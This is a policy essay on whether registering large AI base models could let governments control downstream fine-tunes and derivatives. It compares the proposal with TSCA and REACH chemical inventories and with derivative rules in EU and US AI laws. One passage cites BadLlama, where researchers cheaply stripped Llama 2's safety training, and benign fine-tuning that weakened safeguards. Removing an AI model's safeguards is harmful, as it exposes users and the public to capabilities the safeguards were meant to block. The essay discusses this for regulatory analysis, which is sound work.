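# Can mandatory base model registration control what gets built downstream?

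## What is base model registration, and how is it meant to reach downstream models?

Base model registration is a proposed legal duty for companies that train large AI models to describe each model to a government office before releasing it. The description would cover how big the model is, how it was trained, what it can do, and what tests it has been through. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who has argued for the idea since 2023 with several groups of co-authors, also proposes barring everyone else from using a large model that is not on the register.

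A base model's developer turns it into a chatbot, and thousands of other companies, researchers and hobbyists build their own products from it. No government office could inspect all of those products, but if each one depends on a registered base model, registration might give the government some control over them too.

### From one base model to many products

A model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training on data. A base model (many authors prefer "foundation model") is a general-purpose model, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's GPT, that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A derivative is anything made from another model's weights or outputs, and a downstream developer is anyone who modifies or builds on someone else's model.

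The simplest way to make a derivative is to train an existing model further on new data, which produces a fine-tune. For example, researchers made Meditron, a medical model, by training a copy of Llama further on medical texts.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that also changes how a base model behaves, and its maker can share it without the base model. Someone who wants an image model to imitate one comic artist can download an adapter for that style and attach it to the copy of the model already on their laptop, without changing the original file.

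A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training. For instance, a developer might average the weights of a Llama fine-tune that is good at chemistry with those of another that is good at Spanish, hoping to get a model that is good at both.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company might put a million questions to a large model and train a small one to give the same answers, without copying any of the large model's weights. A model can be both fine-tuned and distilled. Vicuna, an early chatbot, is a version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations people had with ChatGPT, so it builds on both Llama's weights and ChatGPT's outputs.

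How much of this an outsider can do depends on their access to the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through an API (a programming interface), so they can refuse service. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, copy and change. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, for which Meta published the weights but not the training code or data.

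Derivatives are cheap to make, so there are many. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. They note that the Hugging Face Hub website alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of earlier ones. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

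A derivative can also be more dangerous than its parent. Williams and colleagues cite BadLlama, a project in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 while keeping most of its abilities. They also cite a separate experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safeguards by accident. So even if the law requires the original developer to install safeguards, a downstream developer can remove them.

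### The 2023 proposal

The registry idea dates from July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to tell them. They proposed that each country set up a registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, placed slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and the training data.

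Under the scheme, a developer who filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register. Governments would also make it unlawful "to deploy or use the services of an unregistered model", whether the user was a company, a private person or a public body.

These two provisions depend on each other. De-registering a model hurts its developer only if the law also forbids customers to buy the model, because otherwise the developer would keep its market.

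Hadfield and colleagues expected that most of those who complied would be people who meant no harm anyway. They saw this as a benefit, because anyone who dodged such a light requirement would stand out and attract law enforcement's attention. That is plausible for the handful of firms able to train a model like GPT-4, but much less so for the makers of hundreds of thousands of derivatives, most of whom would be missing from the register for innocent reasons.

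Hadfield (2026) has since explained in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the threshold was meant to provide "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for a state's ability to see what it governs. It was supposed to mark where the government's knowledge ends, which is not necessarily where danger begins. A small derivative with a dangerous skill could therefore fall below the threshold even if the threshold was set well for its purpose.

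### The 2024 design

A year later, Hadfield worked out the idea in detail with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng. They suggested four thresholds, meant to exempt every model on the market in January 2024 but cover the next generation. A model that crossed any one of them would have to register.

| What the registry measures | Threshold | Largest existing model, on the authors' 2024 figures |
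|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | 10^26 | about 10^25 |
| Training data, in tokens (word fragments or similar units) | 10^14 | about 1.6 × 10^13 |
| Active parameters, meaning those in use at any one time | 10^12 | probably below the threshold |
| Training compute, for models in high-risk fields | 10^23 | no figure given |

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and toxicity, biology, cybersecurity, and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself. A model counts as high-risk if its developer trained it mainly on data from one of these fields, or if somebody has shown that it makes the field easier to enter. The threshold for these models matters most for derivatives because it is a thousand times lower than the general one, so a much smaller organisation could afford to train a specialised model that reaches it.

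The form itself is longish but mostly asks for things that a developer already knows. It covers:

- the company's legal identity and contact details, and whether the weights, data or code are open
- total and active parameters, training compute, and the amount and types of training data, with tolerances of 5 to 10%
- a general description of the architecture, and the computing capacity of the clusters that trained and run the model
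- the measures that protect the weights against theft
- the results of whatever evaluations the developer has run, with no particular test required
- intended uses, other major uses that came to light during development, and arrangements for monitoring the model after release

McKernon and colleagues would not at first ask where the training data came from or who owns it, because they expected the laboratories to resist. The form also has no field for a parent model, which matters more for derivatives. A developer who built on somebody else's weights could complete the form truthfully without naming the original model.

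Developers would have to register a model before public deployment, meaning before any member of the public gets access through an API or directly. A model can do harm earlier, through a leak of its weights or a loss of control during testing, but the proposal sets the later date because the information is more accurate by then and because laboratories build many models that they never release. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and could group their own related models into families, with a full entry only for the most capable. Nearly everything would be confidential. The public could search for a model but learn little beyond whether it was on the register.

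### Why a register is not a licence

A developer complies with a registration law by filing complete and honest information. Licensing instead requires the developer to get permission, which the authority can refuse. McKernon and colleagues propose registration rather than licensing because a licensing authority has to know what a safe model looks like, and they judged AI safety tests too immature to determine that. Registration could provide the evidence on which a later licensing scheme might be based.

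Other proposals go further. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers requiring a license to deploy the most advanced models, and potentially to develop them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no frontier model should be released, through an API or as open weights, until the government can assure the public that the model is aligned and safe.

De-registration blurs the line between registration and licensing. In 2023 the stated ground for de-registering a model was a bad disclosure. Hadfield now describes suspension as an "off-switch" for a model that turns out to be dangerous, for example when one developer reports a hazardous ability that its competitors have not yet tested for. A government that can suspend a model for being dangerous, and forbid everyone to use it during the suspension, has something very close to the power to refuse a licence, except that it acts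 after release instead of before. It would also need a standard for what is too dangerous, and the lack of one was the reason for avoiding licences.

### Making customers do the checking

McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration mainly through a duty on users. A company must verify that a qualifying model is registered before using it, and is fined if it fails to do so. As a secondary tool, developers can also be fined, either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed daily sum.

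Proponents expect registration to work because governments already make private parties check on each other in other fields. Banks must verify their customers' identities and judge whether their money is legitimate. American pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. Employers must confirm that a new employee may work in the United States, which they can do through a government system called E-Verify. The government doesn't have to carry out every check itself, because banks, pharmacies and employers want to avoid penalties.

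For AI, the registry would give each registered model a unique identifier and a digital certificate, like those that produce a padlock in a web browser. A phone maker or search engine company that wanted to build in a model would look for the certificate, and would probably also demand a contractual guarantee from the developer. A developer without a registration would lose its largest customers first. Foreign developers would face the same pressure because their customers are in the country that requires registration, even though its government may have no direct power over the developers themselves. Hadfield adds that software might check a model's status continually, perhaps at every API call, so that a suspension would take effect almost immediately.

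The comparisons show that such duties are common in law. They are weaker evidence that the duties work, because the 2024 report gives no figures on how many false identities or unauthorised workers the existing checks catch. Registering a model also differs from checking a bank customer's identity, because a model can be copied and altered an hour after its developer registers it, while the customer remains one person with the same identity after opening the account.

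The duty has also narrowed since 2023, when it applied to everyone, including private individuals. By 2024 the authors thought prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money, and they expected the rule to work best between businesses. Hadfield now refers to commercial purchasers.

The duty to check applies only to models that meet the registry's criteria, so a company using a model below the thresholds need not check anything. This exemption is sensible, but it makes a failed search of the register hard to interpret, because the model may be illegal or may be too small to qualify. To tell which, the customer would need the model's compute, data and parameter counts, which the registry would keep confidential for registered models and would never have received for the rest. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee to large clients that a model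 is either registered or exempt, which means the customer would again rely on the seller's word, backed by a contract.

### Seeing, blocking and controlling

A government might use a registry for any of three aims: to see which large models exist and who is responsible for them, to block the use of unregistered models, or to control how derivatives behave, including derivatives of a base model whose developer has done everything right. People can easily shift from arguing for one aim to arguing for another.

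Seeing is the easiest part, and at least one American state is attempting a version of it. Under New York's RAISE Act, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, LexBlog reports. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026 and gave companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue until January 1, 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement identifies the company, its contacts and, if it is privately held, its owners. This makes it closer to a register of companies than a register of models. The act also lacks the second half of Hadfield's proposal. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which describes the law as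 first signed, notes that it does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against building the rules around "the AI model" and suggests regulating frontier firms instead, including all their models and internal practices. That would cover a laboratory's own fine-tunes, but not those that outsiders make from its models.

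Blocking requires the user duty, and control requires more than that. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a start-up, which made it by fine-tuning a registered base model with open weights. What would have to be true for registering the base model to give the government any control over the assistant?

First, the rule has to cover the assistant. Suppose the base model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the fine-tuning took under 1% of that. If the authorities count only the start-up's own training, the assistant's compute is less than a hundredth of the general threshold, and the bank has no duty to check it. If they also count the base model's compute, every fine-tune of that base qualifies, and the register fills with the thousands of low-risk models that McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep out.

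The bank, or an inspector, must also be able to find out which base model the assistant came from. The start-up can tell them, and probably will if it is honest. But it could also remove any label from the weights, and the 2024 form would not have included a question about the base model.

Someone must also be able to refuse to deal with the downstream developer. The bank can decline to buy from the start-up, and the base developer could have cut off the start-up's access if it had been working through an API. But a person who downloads the weights, fine-tunes them and runs the result on their own computer is the developer, the supplier and the customer, so nobody can refuse them. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check the register, and remarks that open models were too small to count as frontier models anyway. The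 point about size no longer applies once a developer releases the weights of a model above the threshold.

Even if all of this goes well, the bank has learned only that the base is registered. That amounts to control only if the base's entry also contains information about the assistant's risks. For example, if the base can help somebody write a computer virus, its derivatives may well have inherited the skill, so a warning about the base or its suspension would be useful. But the entry won't show a danger that fine-tuning introduces. If Llama 2 had been registered, its entry would have been the same before and after the makers of BadLlama removed the safety training.

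## How do chemical inventories decide what may be made and sold?

Chemical regulators have faced a version of this problem since the 1970s. One company makes a solvent, hundreds of others put it into paints, glues and cleaning products, and no agency could inspect them all. The United States and the European Union both keep a list of industrial chemicals and restrict the sale of anything missing from it. In the US, any company can usually make a listed substance and sell it for any industrial purpose, while in the EU each manufacturer or importer has to file its own registration and state the intended uses.

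### The American list

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. According to Applegate's *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* (2008), the Senate committee that drafted it wanted to deal with dangerous chemicals before anyone manufactured them, when nobody had been hurt and no company had spent money on a factory. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body whose 1971 report led to the law, had wanted new chemicals to meet safety standards, which implied something like the licensing of drugs and pesticides. Congress settled for requiring companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then had a limited time to object. Applegate describes this notice as more of a procedural hurdle than a substantive one. Supporters of AI registration made a similar choice when they preferred a register to a licence.

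To regulate new chemicals, a government needs a list of existing ones. According to EPA's *About the TSCA Chemical Substance Inventory*, companies had from January to May 1978 to report the substances that had been in commerce since January 1975. EPA published the resulting list, the TSCA Inventory, in 1979. A second version followed in 1982 with about 62,000 substances, a figure often mistakenly given for the first. A substance only had to be in commerce to get onto the first list, and nobody had to show that it was safe.

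The list covers substances "of a particular molecular identity", plus some complex materials whose composition varies. It leaves out pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, tobacco, nuclear materials and munitions, because other laws regulate them.

A company can claim the exact identity of its substance as confidential, and the public version of the Inventory then lists only a generic name. If a manufacturer can't find a substance on the public list, the substance may be new or may be on the confidential part of the Inventory. A failed search of an AI registry would be just as hard to interpret.

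A company that genuinely intends to make or import a substance can ask EPA to search the full list for it and give a written answer. The company has to supply the exact chemical name, and if its supplier is keeping that secret, it needs a letter of support from the supplier. An AI registry could copy this quite easily. A bank that wants to know whether a start-up's model is exempt could ask the registry office, and the start-up could send the office its compute and parameter counts without showing them to the bank. But EPA answers only companies that plan to make or import a substance, and answering every business that wants to buy a chatbot would be much more work.

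### How a new substance gets in

For a substance that is not on the Inventory, the normal procedure has four steps:

1. At least 90 days before it starts, the company sends EPA a premanufacture notice. This identifies the substance, states what it is for, and passes on whatever the company already knows about its risks.
2. EPA reviews the notice and decides whether to allow the substance, restrict it or block it.
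3. The company starts production, and tells EPA within 30 days of making or importing the first commercial batch.
4. EPA adds the substance to the Inventory, which makes it an "existing" chemical.

EPA receives about 400 of the notices in step 3 each year.

Step 2 used to be optional in practice. If 90 days went by and EPA had done nothing, the company could go ahead. A 2016 reform, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, ended that. EPA's *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act Implementation Activities* confirms that the agency must now make a determination on every notice before manufacturing can begin. Uyesato and Bergkamp, in *Reformed TSCA and REACH*, set out the possible results:

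- If EPA finds that the substance is not likely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company can start at once.
- If EPA finds that the substance does present an unreasonable risk, it must take regulatory action against that risk.
- If EPA doesn't have enough information to decide, it must issue an order that protects people in the meantime, and the company may make the substance only on the order's terms.

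EPA also issues an order when it finds that a substance "may" present an unreasonable risk, which is now the usual finding. In roughly the first half of 2026, it made only 13 "not likely" findings, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Every other completed review ended in a "may present" finding.

Since 2016 the American system has looked much more like licensing. It also suggests a reply to one argument against licensing AI models, that nobody yet knows what a safe model looks like. EPA often doesn't know whether a new chemical is safe either, but it can let the company begin under restrictions while somebody produces the missing information. It doesn't have to approve or reject the chemical outright before it knows.

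This has led to delays. EPA regularly misses its 90-day deadline, and Beveridge & Diamond put its backlog at 571 submissions on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. Companies cause some of the delay. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows 427 notices and 137 exemption applications under review in April 2025. Of the notices, 136 were waiting for the companies, and 81 of those needed only the company's signature on an order.

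Before 2016, a substance could go on the market unexamined if EPA's review was slow, but now it has to wait for the review, even if it might be useful. EPA has trouble keeping up with a caseload in the hundreds. An AI registry that required a finding for each model would have a far longer queue, and it would have to choose between letting unexamined models through and holding back possibly useful ones.

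### Conditions that bind every maker

An order covers only the company that receives it. An order that the company agrees to and signs is usually called a consent order.

Suppose a company notifies EPA of a new solvent for use inside sealed factory equipment. EPA thinks the vapour might harm workers, so it signs an order with the company that allows the solvent only in sealed equipment. The company starts production and EPA adds the solvent to the Inventory. A competitor can now make the solvent without sending a notice. The competitor never signed the order, so it could sell the solvent in spray cans.

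EPA closes this gap with a significant new use rule. The rule names uses of a substance, such as any use outside sealed equipment, and anyone who wants to make or process the substance for one of them must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. EPA then reviews that use much as it would review a new chemical, and since 2016 it has had to reach a finding on these uses too. The Environmental Law Institute's *Glossary* lists what EPA must consider when it decides that a use is significant and new: how much of the substance companies are likely to make, whether the use changes the kind of exposure or increases its amount or length, and how people will make, distribute and dispose of the substance.

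After EPA issues an order, TSCA gives it 90 days to either start making a matching rule or decide against one. Beveridge & Diamond count 64 final and 56 proposed rules in the first six months of 2026, all for substances submitted through premanufacture notices. The Inventory also flags substances that have restrictions, so a company that looks one up can see that it needs to check what the restrictions are.

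This part of TSCA comes closest to what base model registration would need. The rule applies to the substance no matter who handles it, so it covers companies that EPA has never dealt with, including processors who only buy the substance. A similar rule for AI might let anyone build customer-service tools on a registered base model, but require notice from anyone who planned to train it further on virology data or remove its safety training. Such a rule could build on the 2024 registry design, in which developers state a model's intended uses on the registration form. But the design sets no consequence when a downstream developer does something else.

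Such a rule requires EPA to anticipate the spray can, or at least to define the permitted use narrowly enough to exclude it. That seems manageable for a solvent, which has a limited number of plausible uses. It would be much harder for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know many of the ways people use it. A regulator could instead list the few uses that worry it most and accept that it would miss any that nobody had thought of.

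### The main exemptions

TSCA exempts several kinds of new substance from the full premanufacture notice.

| Exemption | Who qualifies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low volume | Makers or importers of 10,000 kg a year or less | Notify EPA 30 days ahead |
| Low release and low exposure | Substances that almost nobody will touch, breathe or drink (for example, no more than 1 mg a year through drinking water) | Notify EPA 30 days ahead and show that the criteria will be met |
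| Test marketing | A fixed amount, for a limited number of customers and a set period | Apply to EPA |
| Research and development | Substances used only for research | No premanufacture notice |

Certain polymers are also exempt. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company using the low-volume or low-release exemption could start if EPA had not acted within 30 days, so the old default still applied to these substances after Congress had abolished it for the rest. EPA revised its new-chemicals rules, including those for low-volume substances, in December 2024, and environmental groups have challenged the revision in a federal appeals court.

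Exempt substances do not go on the Inventory, so they remain legally new however long a company has been making them. Unlike a listing, which applies to a substance whoever makes it, an exemption covers only the company that claimed it, so the next company that wants to make the substance has to send its own notice or claim its own exemption. EPA lets several companies use the low-volume exemption for the same substance only if it decides that their combined output is not a hazard.

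Exempting small quantities makes sense for chemicals because harm usually depends on dose, but it fits AI less well. BadLlama took very little computing power to make, so a threshold based on the size of the change would have exempted it. There is also no obvious equivalent of adding up total output, since one small file can serve any number of users.

### What a listing opens up

If a substance has no significant new use rule, TSCA mainly controls its entry onto the inventory. After that, any company can make it, in any amount and for any use that TSCA covers, without telling EPA first. This applies to nearly every substance that EPA accepted when the inventory began.

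Substances that have dropped out of use are a partial exception. The Inventory held 86,862 chemicals in the August 2025 update, but only 42,578 were active, meaning known to be in commerce, according to EPA's *Now Available* (2025). Since August 2019, anyone who wants to bring back an inactive one has had to notify EPA first, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller explains. This is only a notice, and EPA changes the substance's label to active when it receives it.

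To restrict a listed substance, EPA normally has to carry out a full risk evaluation and then write a rule, which takes years. For example, Uyesato and Bergkamp report that EPA proposed restrictions on N-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent in paint strippers, in January 2017. EPA completed a risk evaluation in December 2020 and proposed a new rule in June 2024. The law requires a final rule within two years of the evaluation, but by mid-2026 EPA had not issued one, more than nine years after the original proposal.

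The rest of the programme is also behind. A court-approved settlement requires EPA to finish eleven risk evaluations in 2026, and it had finished one by the end of June. It had still not published drafts for seven of the others, even though it set their scope in August 2020.

Hadfield's "off-switch" for dangerous models depends on the government acting much faster than EPA usually does under TSCA. Applegate notes that TSCA lets EPA move relatively quickly against an imminent hazard. But the ordinary route is slow because companies have built products around the substance, EPA has to justify each restriction with evidence, and manufacturers can challenge the restriction in court. All three obstacles would apply to a base model that thousands of businesses depend on.

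### How the European Union does it

The EU adopted its own law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), at the end of 2006. Applegate argues that REACH's drafters treated thirty years of TSCA largely as a list of mistakes to avoid, but kept many of its foundations, such as regulating each chemical separately and considering costs.

The largest change was that REACH stopped favouring old substances. Anyone who makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, however old the substance is. Under the article headed "No data, no market", a company that has not supplied the required information may not manufacture or sell the substance. Companies already selling old substances had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register them, depending on the hazard and the volume.

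A second company cannot rely on the first company's registration. It has to join the existing registrants because the authorities want only one registration for each substance, according to Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation*. It usually pays a share of the testing costs. The agency therefore knows who makes each substance, which the American Inventory was not designed to show.

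Under REACH, the European Chemicals Agency checks that a registration file is complete, but it does not have to find the substance safe before sales begin. The reformed US law, TSCA, is stricter than REACH about new substances and far more lenient about existing ones.

REACH also puts duties on downstream users, businesses that use a chemical in their work without making or importing it. The registration describes the uses that the manufacturer knows about and supports. If the substance is hazardous, the supplier must send its customers a safety data sheet, which explains the dangers and how to handle them. For hazardous substances registered at ten tonnes a year or more, the sheet generally comes with descriptions of the conditions under which each supported use is safe.

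A furniture factory that buys a varnish ingredient must compare those descriptions with how it uses the ingredient. If the sheet covers brushing but the factory sprays, the factory can switch to brushes, ask the supplier to assess spraying and add it, or look for another supplier who already covers it. It can also write its own safety assessment and report the use to the agency. A business that departs from the assessed use is generally responsible for assessing the new one, though there are exceptions, including one for businesses that use less than a tonne a year.

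REACH is a better model for AI derivatives than the American Inventory. If a similar rule applied to the start-up that sold its assistant to a bank, the base model's developer would have to state which kinds of modification and use its safety tests covered, and pass that information on with the weights. The start-up would have little to do if it stayed within those limits. If it went outside them, it would have to test the assistant and report the results, which would give the registry a record of the assistant.

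Chemical suppliers know their customers because they have to deliver the chemicals. A developer that publishes open weights can attach a document to the download, but it may not know who has downloaded them. A downstream developer could follow the document, but asking the original developer to cover another use would be harder, since the original developer gets nothing from the arrangement and may have moved on to its next model.

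REACH uses registration to collect information and relies on separate rules to forbid or limit the most dangerous substances. The EU identifies "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things, and can place them on a list for authorisation. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission for that particular use. The EU can also restrict the making, sale or use of any substance, and a restriction binds everyone, registered or not. Uyesato and Bergkamp consider the coordination between these parts of REACH weak.

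### What happened to the old substances

Before REACH, the EU treated old substances much as the US did. It accepted whatever was on the market in September 1981 and required testing for anything newer. Twenty years later, in a 2001 white paper that led to REACH, the European Commission counted 100,106 existing substances and about 2,700 new ones. It estimated that about 30,000 of the existing substances were sold in amounts above one tonne a year, and that existing substances, which the testing rules for new substances did not cover, made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market.

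In the United States, too, about seven in ten of the substances on EPA's Inventory today were already listed in 1982, assuming EPA has removed few since then.

Easy treatment for old substances also gives companies an incentive not to invent new ones. The Environmental Law Institute defines a "new chemicals bias", in which a new substance faces restrictions while an existing one that is equally or more hazardous does not. A company with a somewhat safer replacement for an old solvent may have to wait for a review and then accept an order, while its competitor keeps selling the old solvent.

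The size of the effect is much less clear. The EU's 2,700 new substances average about 135 a year, while EPA receives notice of about 400 new substances entering production each year. The EU required testing for new substances from just 10 kg a year, whereas US companies must submit only the information they already have, so the gap fits the idea that compulsory testing deterred companies. But this is weak evidence, because the figures come from different decades and an industry may produce fewer new molecules for many reasons unrelated to the law. The figures also don't show how many of the substances that were never introduced would have been safer than the ones they would have replaced.

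The Commission thought the old system held back innovation. REACH removed the main cause by raising the threshold for new substances from 10 kg to one tonne and applying the same threshold to old ones.

The 2024 design for an AI registry would similarly exempt all models already on the market. This would probably matter less than it did for chemicals.

Most AI models are out of date within a year or two, whereas a solvent can stay useful for a century, so exempt models would soon make up little of the market. But an old open-weight model that is already capable enough to be dangerous if misused would remain available as an unregistered base. A developer who wanted to avoid the register would have a reason to start from it.

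### Where the reforms stand in late 2026

In the US, the immediate question is whether EPA will have enough money for its TSCA work. Company fees fund part of that work, including about $4.3 million for each risk evaluation of a high-priority chemical, but EPA's authority to collect them was due to expire on September 30, 2026. On November 12, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) still listed renewal among the tasks Congress might finish before its session ended. EPA has also proposed cutting the equivalent of about 61 full-time staff from TSCA work.

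Early in the year, Republicans on the relevant House and Senate committees circulated drafts that would renew fees and significantly change TSCA. Democrats responded coolly to both. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law. Aidala thinks substantive changes are unlikely in the current session, and Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

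The European Commission has given up on a full revision of REACH, which it had promised in 2020 and postponed several times. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal because companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without Parliament's involvement, and might do so to demand more data on substances sold in small amounts. In September 2026, Lorusso wrote in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that it was not yet clear which changes the Commission would pursue.

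EU ministers approved simpler rules for chemical labels in November. The regulation also postpones an earlier set of labelling changes from January 2028 to January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

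## When does a modified model count as a new model?

Any register of models needs a rule for when a changed model requires its own entry. A narrow rule would miss dangerous fine-tunes, and a broad one would fill the register with harmless ones. Chemical regulators faced a similar problem when companies began selling familiar substances as extremely small particles.

### Same molecule, different behaviour

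EPA decides whether a substance is already on the TSCA Inventory by comparing molecular identities. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains that identity depends on the number and types of atoms in a molecule, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Graphite and diamond are both pure carbon, but they count as two substances because their atoms are arranged differently.

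Particle size makes no difference to this test. According to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a substance at the nanoscale (roughly 1 to 100 nanometres) may be stronger, lighter or more reactive than the same substance in larger pieces. Its toxicity may differ too.

In 2008 EPA confirmed that the nanoscale form of a listed substance is an existing chemical, even if nobody has told the agency about that form. A manufacturer could therefore start selling it without a premanufacture notice. Some nanomaterials still needed a notice. Carbon nanotubes, for example, may have no larger counterpart with the same molecular identity.

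J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, objected that under this approach the agency could not even identify which substances were nanomaterials, according to analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*. He wanted EPA to use its power over significant new uses instead.

EPA kept the identity test, but a rule that took effect in August 2017 required companies that made or processed certain existing substances at the nanoscale to report once on their production volumes, methods, uses, exposures and safety data. EPA (2017) explains that the rule covered a nanoscale form only if it also had unique and novel properties, as with a pigment that adds blue tones only at the nanoscale. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, companies have to report separately on each "discrete form" of a substance, so two forms can share one Inventory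 listing and still require two reports.

The EU went further with the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018). Since January 1, 2020, it has required registrants to describe the nanoforms of their substance by size, shape and surface properties, and to show that each is safe. Registrants can group similar nanoforms if they can justify treating them alike, but they cannot reuse one form's test results for another just because the two share a molecular structure. A factory whose process creates a new nanoform has the same choices as it would for any other use its supplier has not assessed.

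Both governments kept the definition of a substance unchanged and asked for separate information about its forms. A model registry could similarly have one entry for each base model and ask for extra evidence about some of its derivatives, but it would still need a rule for choosing which ones.

### Proposed and enacted rules for models

McKernon and colleagues base their model families on drug registration. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register several strengths of a drug together if they have the same active ingredient. Similarly, a developer would report only a name for each model in a family except the most capable one. They wanted this because a family can contain many models. GPT-3 was a family of eight when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty.

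McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring a complete entry for a new version if it exceeds the most capable member of its family by, for example, 20% in parameters, training compute or training data. Once reliable tests exist, a 20% better score on a test of a dangerous ability would also require a complete entry. They suggest a new family for any model deployed more than two years after its first registration, because training methods improve and a model of the same size may by then be much more capable.

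On a literal reading, the baseline for the 20% threshold rises with every release. A developer could release ten versions in two years, each 19% larger than the last, and end up with a model almost six times the original size without filing a second complete entry. Measuring growth from the last complete entry would fix this.

The family rule would not help with derivatives made by outsiders, because it covers a developer's own models and a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model has no family to put it in. The rule also misses some changes that the original developer might make, such as removing a model's safety training, which doesn't noticeably alter the model's size or the amount of compute and data used to train it.

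The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but doesn't specify when someone other than the original developer becomes the provider of a model they modify. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

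If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the fixed replacement is one third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models than for people who make the same change to small ones.

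A modifier whose model counts as new usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the base model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of assessing and reducing that risk.

Under these guidelines, the original provider's own later training never produces a new model, even if it involves distillation or merging, so the same change has different legal effects depending on who makes it. This makes some sense because the original provider already has to keep its documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot foresee the effects of a modification above the one-third threshold, which implies that it should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. But anticipating what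 thousands of strangers might do to a model is much harder than testing one's own changes.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission uses them to guide enforcement, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so these powers should affect few of them.

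California's legislature tried a fixed threshold in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning one of them produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That operations threshold is 30% of the original training compute for the smallest covered model, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

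SB 1047 also classed fine-tunes below its threshold as "covered model derivatives", and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that they did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Every derivative of a covered model would therefore have had a responsible developer, but a developer who published open weights would have been responsible for modifications made by strangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it concentrated on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

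California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026 and has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A company that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 2 × 10^25 on later training exceeds the threshold. The law doesn't cover an outsider who fine-tunes the finished model unless they use, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its model, but the law doesn't define "substantially".

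New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions, after amendments in 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

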